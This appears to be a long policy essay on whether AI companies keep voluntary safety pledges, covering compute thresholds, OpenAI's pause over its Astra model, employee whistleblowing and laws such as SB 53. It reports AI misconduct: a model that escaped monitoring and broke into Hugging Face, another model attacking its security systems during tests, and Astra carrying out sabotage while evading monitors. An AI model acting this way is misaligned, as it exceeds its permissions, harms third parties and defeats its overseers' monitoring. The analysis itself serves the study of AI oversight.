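AI is improving quickly, but how much the pace has increased is disputed. Even at the slower estimate, AI can change considerably between when a company makes a promise and when it applies it. OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025 and applied it to Astra 16 months later. In that time, task length would have grown about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, or about 24-fold if it doubled every three and a half months.

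### Why thresholds in computing power age badly

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as 10²⁶ operations. Developers know before training how much computing power a model will use and can measure it easily, while testing for dangerous abilities may take months. But computing power only roughly indicates what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

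Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and that better methods cut the requirement by a factor of three each year:

operations needed after t years = 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

After three years, a company could train an equally capable model with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4% of the threshold. The rule would no longer cover models as capable as those it was written for, but it could still cover a less capable model that a company had trained inefficiently.

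A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would have to guess how fast methods were improving. Companies can also avoid the problem by not tying their own promises to such thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power, although its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws, uses them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a limit on computing power, such a limit would take account of better pretraining methods. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own figures, which also show loss falling over time. But Kaplan points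 out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss.

Thresholds based directly on dangerous abilities don't have this problem, but someone has to recognise when a model has crossed them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

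Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how this can lead to disputes. In early November 2026, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, at which AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it, relying on a report by colleagues at METR, who had unusually good access to the company. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret it. Outsiders therefore can't determine whether the promise attached to the threshold already applies.

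### The cost of waiting

If rivals' abilities double every T months, a company that makes no progress for d months falls behind by a factor of 2^(d/T). A two-month delay gives its rivals a 22% lead when abilities double every seven months, but a 49% lead when they double every three and a half. The wording of a promise to delay can stay the same while c, the company's loss from the delay, rises.

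This calculation probably overstates the commercial loss, because customers do not value a model in proportion to the length of the tasks it can finish. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work, a company may lose less business during a delay than its benchmark scores suggest. The company could also keep improving its next model while holding back the current one, unless it has promised to stop training too.

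Faster progress also leaves less time to build safeguards. Suppose a company starts work on them when some ability of its models is at a tenth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months, the company has about 23 months before a model reaches that level. If it doubles every three and a half months, the company has less than 12. A company that needed 18 months to build the safeguards would be ready in the first case but would have to pause for more than six months in the second.

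### What did OpenAI pause in August 2026?

OpenAI's second framework required safeguards during the development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for that level. It expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

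Many accounts of what happened next suggest that OpenAI rated Astra Critical and then stopped a large training run. OpenAI's own posts describe a more complicated sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in, disclosed in July | Paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls |
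| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), did not promise to stop all work on Astra. Some training and testing already met the stricter controls and could continue. Many other tasks were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

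The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it four days before confirming the Critical rating, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Its posts don't give the hold's start date, but the hold lasted at least ten days. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Accounts of the reason for the pause differ. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that it had committed OpenAI to pausing. But OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. Only the measures of 7 August were clearly a response to Astra's test results.

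The break-in also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which was not running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and tests in which its most capable models used tools. It estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

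### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI kept the part of its promise that required stronger safeguards during development. It acted before it was certain that Astra was Critical, stopped work that lacked the new protections and accepted a delay. It did this while its main rival, Anthropic, carried on. On 14 August Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

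It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. "Halt further development" could mean stopping all training of Astra, which OpenAI did not do. But the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI announced its stricter controls on the same day as its concerns about Astra. On a literal reading, the company could have ended the halt almost immediately by writing down a standard. It also didn't confirm that Astra was Critical until September, when the new controls were already in place.

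OpenAI therefore kept its promise, though the promise was rather undemanding. It had been expected to update the framework first, but its posts on Astra's rating and release announced safeguards and no new framework. As a result, outsiders had little chance to object to OpenAI's response before it took effect.

The original framework of December 2023 set a different test. OpenAI would deploy a model only if the remaining risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the "medium" level, and OpenAI's posts on Astra give no score on the old scale, so nobody outside the company can say whether Astra would have passed the original test.

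OpenAI's evidence that the new safeguards were sufficient came mostly from its own tests. In one, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for Sol.

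However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The company had made monitoring one of its main safeguards only weeks earlier.

The episode is also weak evidence that the promise caused the delay. After one of its models had broken into another company, OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten security even without a published framework. Later that month it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). That decision suggests the company's caution lasted beyond one launch, but does not show how much of that caution came from the framework.

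### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists made a similar promise in another fast-moving field, and kept it. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined pieces of DNA and copied them inside bacteria. Other scientists soon worried that someone might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Paul Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

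The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its risk, although some experiments should still wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed rules for the researchers it funded. No breach of the moratorium itself seems to have come to light.

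Scientists gave up little under the moratorium. It covered only two kinds of experiment, so laboratories could continue other work, and scientists knew that a conference would soon reconsider it. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and some of the people who gave up the experiments had written the letter.

Breaking the moratorium would also have brought scientists little reward. They depended on public grants and competed mainly for credit, which they could get only by publishing, and publication would have revealed the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without publishing its training methods, and can use the model internally before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

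Commercial competition soon tested the biologists' restraint. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to copy the gene for insulin, a potentially valuable product. The team used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such work. When the researchers recognised the problem, they destroyed the material and repeated the experiment with an approved alternative. They had broken the rules that came after the moratorium, not the moratorium itself, and the breach was probably harmless. But it suggests that the moratorium might have been harder to keep if it had lasted into the race for products.

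The moratorium is therefore good evidence that competitors can hold back for several months when they agree on a narrow limit and expect it to end. OpenAI's shorter delay is consistent with that. We can infer little from either case about whether companies would stop for years, or until they solved a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

### Can speed help companies keep promises?

One advantage of rapid progress is that companies find out sooner whether their promises work. The chemical association took 13 years to decide that outside auditors should check its members. OpenAI's rule about Critical models was first tested after 16 months, and the company responded to the gap in its monitoring within weeks. Managers also have less time to change their minds or leave when a promise applies for only a few months.

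Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a positive sign. According to Axios, she argues that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and need not fix the length of a delay in advance. This flexibility suits a fast-moving field, because nobody can know in 2025 how long it will take to secure a model in 2026. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended. A company that sets its own delay can shorten it when a competitor is about to release a better model.

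Quick repairs also depend on quick feedback. A break-in at another company is hard to ignore, and OpenAI could study what went wrong. Companies won't get such clear warning of every danger, and a fix for the last model may not work on the next one, as Astra's ability to evade monitors suggests. Rapid progress therefore helps most with promises about security and testing, where failures show up early and companies can correct them. It does more harm to promises to stop, because the company has more and more to lose by stopping while it is still working out what would make it safe to continue.

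A company could reduce this problem by defining the safeguards for each threshold before it trains a model that might reach the level below. Anthropic had made a similar promise about tests but withdrew it in March 2025.

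## Do employees make AI companies keep their promises?

An AI company's staff can see lapses that outsiders can't, such as a rushed test or a monitoring system that nobody switched on. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, warned that models running inside the companies may have had little safety testing. Outsiders would learn of this only if the company or an employee told them.

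Employees can also resign if a company breaks a promise. Few people know how to train the most capable models, so losing even a small team can delay a company and help a rival. Some employees took their jobs partly because of what the company had promised. Well-informed staff make a breach more likely to become public, and the threat of resignations gives the company a reason not to break or revise its promises.

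But several things must go right before staff can correct a lapse. Someone must notice it, raise it internally and persuade a manager who can fix it. If the manager does nothing, someone must go public, and the publicity must then change the company's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff notice 80% of lapses and raise half of those, and that managers act on 40% of the concerns they hear. Staff publicise a fifth of the concerns that managers ignore, and the company gives way half the time:

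corrected internally = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16%

corrected after publicity = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.4%

About 18% of lapses get corrected. That share would rise to about 26% if managers acted on 60% of concerns, but only to about 21% if staff instead publicised twice as many of the concerns managers ignore. The two routes are connected, though, since some managers listen only because they fear a leak.

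### The revolt that restored Sam Altman

The largest display of staff power at an AI company had little to do with a safety pledge. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors left the board.

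The threat to leave was credible because almost all the employees joined it and had other jobs waiting. Many also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Nobody can tell how much this motivated them compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board for explaining so little. But the board was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and the revolt weakened it, which shows that employees can use their power against the people meant to hold a company to its promises.

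### Departures and demands in 2024 and 2025

Four months before the revolt, OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never come close to providing the promised share. The departures made the shortfall public, but OpenAI dissolved the team without providing the promised computing power, and soon set up a board committee on safety and security.

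Another departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had more success. Employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI after leaving could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press published the terms, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the restriction. Whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, according to The Information. The terms were embarrassing, and OpenAI could drop them without delaying any models.

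In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, but no company seems to have accepted all four demands.

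Former staff also tried to preserve the non-profit's control over OpenAI's business. In April 2025, 12 of them asked a court to let them support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's restructuring. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had used the non-profit's control to attract recruits. In May OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would stay in charge. It had been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had far more power to block the restructuring than the former employees did.

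Google's employees won a promise from the company in 2018, but it did not last. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, a trivial amount for Google. In 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind called for an end to military contracts, with no evident success. Google withdrew its promise about weapons in February 2025.

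### The warnings OpenAI's executives received

On 29 September 2026, the day OpenAI signed the White House accord, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

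According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for them. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some development and was strengthening its research and testing environments, but none of these statements directly addresses the emails.

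Staff noticed a problem and told the right people, but the executives did not act. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for its riskiest training and tests only after the break-in. One story cannot establish how often executives ignore such warnings, because journalists are most likely to hear about the ones that came true. A company that acted on 98 of 100 warnings could still be the subject of a story like this. Still, the emails are the clearest evidence so far that executives at a leading AI company can put a release schedule ahead of a specific internal warning.

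### Staff protests in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition for an international mechanism to slow AI development, was the year's largest staff letter, but it put little pressure on employers because it asked the US government to act. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. An employee who signs the same letter as the boss takes less risk than one who accuses the boss of breaking a promise. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added, though, that he wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

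Jacob Coxon was more confrontational when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He criticised the race as a whole and did not accuse either company of breaking a particular pledge.

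*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers then publicly agreed with some of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both wrote this while still employed at Anthropic, which suggests that its staff could criticise the industry quite openly.

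Within days, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people and drew support in Congress, so they probably added to the pressure. But the companies were already facing questions about the summer's break-ins, so the resignation was at most one cause.

In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned after three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing the problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI answered that it was continuing to improve its safety measures, but it does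 not seem to have announced any change in response.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information.

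The dismissed employees dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he pointed out that talking to METR had been his job (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such investigations while this one was under way. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had already asked the IT department to remove, and she reported it within minutes.

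OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out. It told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting personnel records, but its remaining employees must guess what is safe to share.

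In the letter, the three also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked it to stop making its models harder to monitor and to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Agreeing required little of OpenAI, and a more demanding test is how much the evaluators will actually get to see.

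### Why staff may keep quiet

Employees who own shares can lose money when their company slows down. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a delay reduced the company's value by 10%. Companies may also give employees shares to keep them quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that American companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their finances. The misreporting companies that gave more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. The study can't rule out every other explanation, but its results fit the concern that staff at AI companies, who may hold shares worth far more than their salaries, have a financial reason to stay silent.

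Shares can also make it easier to leave. An employee who has sold enough of them can afford to resign, and Anthropic's stock market listing will eventually give many people that choice. Unvested shares make leaving harder, because an employee receives them only by staying.

Employees may also struggle to prove that a company broke a promise without violating legitimate confidentiality rules, because the evidence is often information the company has good reason to protect. A document showing that a safeguard is weak, for example, could help an attacker as well as an auditor. Employees can resign and speak in general terms, as Coxon and Robinson did, but general criticism rarely establishes that a company breached a particular pledge.

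Resignations also remove the people most likely to object next time. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers would protest against a broken promise. If 20 of them resign over the first breach, and only two of their 20 replacements would protest, the company will have 22 potential protesters at the next breach. Those who leave may still strengthen a more careful rival, as Leike may have done by joining Anthropic.

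Employees' loyalty to the mission can strengthen or weaken a company's promise. People who joined to make AI safe may object when the company neglects safety. But if they also believe their company is the most responsible AI developer, they may accept a weaker promise to keep it ahead of its competitors. Coxon and Marks both described this reasoning. No mass staff protest seems to have followed Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, and many of its employees may have sincerely agreed with the change.

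### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy is supposed to tell employees whom they can approach, what the company will investigate and how it will protect them. OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its full policy, after the scandal over its exit terms. Anthropic later published its own. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed this and noted that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments.

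In late 2025, Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct was public but that it also had several internal whistleblowing policies (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Alibaba's public code of ethics promises protection from retaliation and tells employees to approach a compliance officer, but it refers to separate whistleblower rules that the institute did not find published (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). One AI company, which The Information does not name, sent a cease-and-desist letter to the initiative campaigning for companies to publish these policies.

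A published whistleblowing policy can still be weak. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI's policy for promising few specific protections. Most OpenAI employees have contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time, and they could lose large future payouts if it did. Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

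A company's conduct can also undermine a reasonable policy. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality in 2026 but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In the best-known case, Meta obtained an arbitrator's order in March 2025 that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her memoir, which criticised the company. The book was mostly about matters other than AI safety, but an employee with concerns about AI could reasonably worry about similar treatment.

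When AIWI began its campaign in 2025, none of the major AI companies published data on how their whistleblowing systems performed, according to *Call on AI Companies*. Even a count of reports received and upheld would help, though it would be as hard to interpret as a count of AI incidents.

### Whistleblowers and champions in older industries

Employees play an important part in exposing wrongdoing in other industries, but they often report retaliation for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, a larger share than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The sample contains only frauds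 that were eventually exposed, so it can't show how often employees knew about a fraud and stayed silent.

Some employees don't raise concerns even with their bosses, let alone with journalists. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% said they had felt unable at least once to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample was small and not specific to dangerous industries. Speaking up doesn't always work either. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next day.

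Companies whose employees report more problems internally seem to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines later. Stubben and Welch (2020) found this pattern in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, which analysed more than a million internal reports by employees at American companies. The reports may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies may encourage more reporting, but the finding is a reason not to treat a large number of complaints as proof of a bad company.

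Exposure may also prevent later misconduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies that had faced whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that had not. The first group became less likely to misreport their finances, and the improvement lasted at least two years. However, financial reporting is subject to legal standards and regulators' penalties, which may not apply to an AI company that breaks its own safety pledge.

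Employees can also get a company to adopt stricter rules. In *Greening the Firm* (2000), Aseem Prakash studied how the health-care companies Baxter and Eli Lilly chose environmental policies that went beyond the law. When a policy had no clear financial benefit, its adoption depended on managers who could persuade or overrule sceptical colleagues. Two companies are too few to show how often this works. Balesni's work on monitorability was a similar attempt to build support inside the company, and he wrote that he had discussed it with directors and executives. His dismissal shows that such an effort can quickly lose the person promoting it.

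### Are AI employees unusually powerful?

AI employees have some unusual advantages. Their skills are scarce, rivals want to hire them, and the press follows their resignations closely. Few chemical workers could have reached 100 million people with a resignation letter. But the cases suggest that these advantages bring attention more reliably than they change expensive decisions. Staff succeeded when they wanted Altman back, opposed a small military contract, and objected to embarrassing exit terms. They failed when they asked for a fifth of OpenAI's computing power or for better monitoring that executives thought would delay a release.

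The November 2023 revolt is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company broke a safety pledge. A safety team that wanted a delay would be a minority, and the delay might lose many of its colleagues money. The team's bargaining power may also shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, because the company would need fewer people.

Staff are better at exposing lapses than at preventing them. The public learned about the missing computing power and the ignored emails only after the harm had occurred. Fear of exposure may have prevented other breaches, possibly many, but nobody has measured this effect.

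Exposure also does little to stop a company from openly revising its promise, because there is nothing to leak. To prevent such a revision, employees would have to make it damaging to the company, for instance by threatening to leave in large numbers, and they have not yet done so over a safety pledge.

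## What changes when the law reaches voluntary promises?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, whereas no state could fine a chemical company for neglecting Responsible Care. If a researcher in 2028 finds that AI companies kept their safety pledges better than chemical companies kept Responsible Care, the reason might be that the AI companies were obeying the law, rather than their fame or their outspoken staff.

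Law can also make a code look less effective than it is. In 1992 federal workplace regulators required many chemical plants to manage the risk of fires, explosions and leaks, whether or not their owners belonged to Responsible Care. Such rules shrink the difference between members and non-members even when a code is working.

### Do companies keep promises better under inspection?

Short and Toffel (2010) studied this question in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. From 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency offered lower fines to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. A facility that took up the offer was in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel compared these facilities with similar ones that made no such commitment, to see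 whether compliance improved after a facility made the commitment.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-police when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that such threats can weaken managers' sense that complying is the right thing to do. Facilities with poor compliance records, where regulators most needed self-policing to work, were less likely to follow through.

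Regulators do not choose at random which facilities to watch, so some of the difference may come from the kind of facility they chose. The promise was also unusual because it only committed facilities to obey laws that already bound them, whereas most AI pledges cover conduct that no law prohibits. An inspector who found a leaking valve in 1998 could fine the plant regardless of what it had promised, but an inspector who found a weak test for biological weapons at an AI company would usually have only the company's own framework to enforce.

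### Promising in order to avoid a law

Many economists think companies regulate themselves mainly to forestall legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argue that lobbying for a law takes effort, so companies can prevent one by improving just enough that their critics no longer think lobbying is worthwhile. They treated higher membership in conservation groups as a sign that new regulation was more likely, and found that toxic releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to such groups.

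Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. If following a voluntary code would cut that chance to 10%, doing so saves the company 30 on average and is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But if lawmakers check only who signed, the company can get the same benefit by signing and doing nothing. And if the law becomes unlikely for other reasons, such as an election, the company gains little from the code and would be less likely to follow it, even though neither the company nor its promise had changed.

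The theory is consistent with Short and Toffel's findings if the threat of law leads companies to make promises and surveillance gets them to keep those promises. AI companies do face such threats. They signed the September 2026 accord while a bill on frontier AI was before Congress, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a proposal for "speed limits" on AI development. By Short and Toffel's reasoning, those threats help explain why companies sign, but give less reason to expect them to follow through.

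### California's SB 53

California went beyond threats and passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

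These large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside evaluators and the risks of using a model inside the company. But each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. An earlier draft of the bill set no particular standards for companies' plans, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

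A company can still rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new rule on 30 March. Hiding the change would be risky, though, because with each new model the company must publish a report on the steps it took to fulfil its framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance is a separate violation.

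The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. That is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company the law counts as large. Lawmakers first proposed $10 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The analysis also lists other concessions, including limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm and making companies' assessments of the risks of internal use confidential.

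The narrower definition of an incident soon mattered. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, so an AI system that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody does not qualify on that ground. The break-in could still qualify if the system deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, or if it caused a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

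The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may exclude more models than lawmakers intended. Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

### Whistleblowers under SB 53

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send them monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

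But the special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments, which also excluded contractors. A researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

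Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, therefore could not have relied on this protection for those communications alone.

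### The EU code and New York's law

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties directly, and a voluntary code gives companies one way to meet them. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

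The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow formal European standards, though people often say that following the code creates it too. Until those standards exist, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate that it has met its obligations. The practical advantage is similar, since the European Commission has said it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code, while a company that hasn't signed must show compliance some other way.

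Signatories write their own frameworks but cannot edit the code, which requires each of them to assess four risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and to define measurable levels of risk. A signatory that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A signatory could leave the code, but the Act would still apply to it.

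Breaking the code is not automatically illegal, but the Commission can fine a company for violating the Act, and has been able to do so for general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is higher. Large companies could therefore face much larger fines from the Commission than from California.

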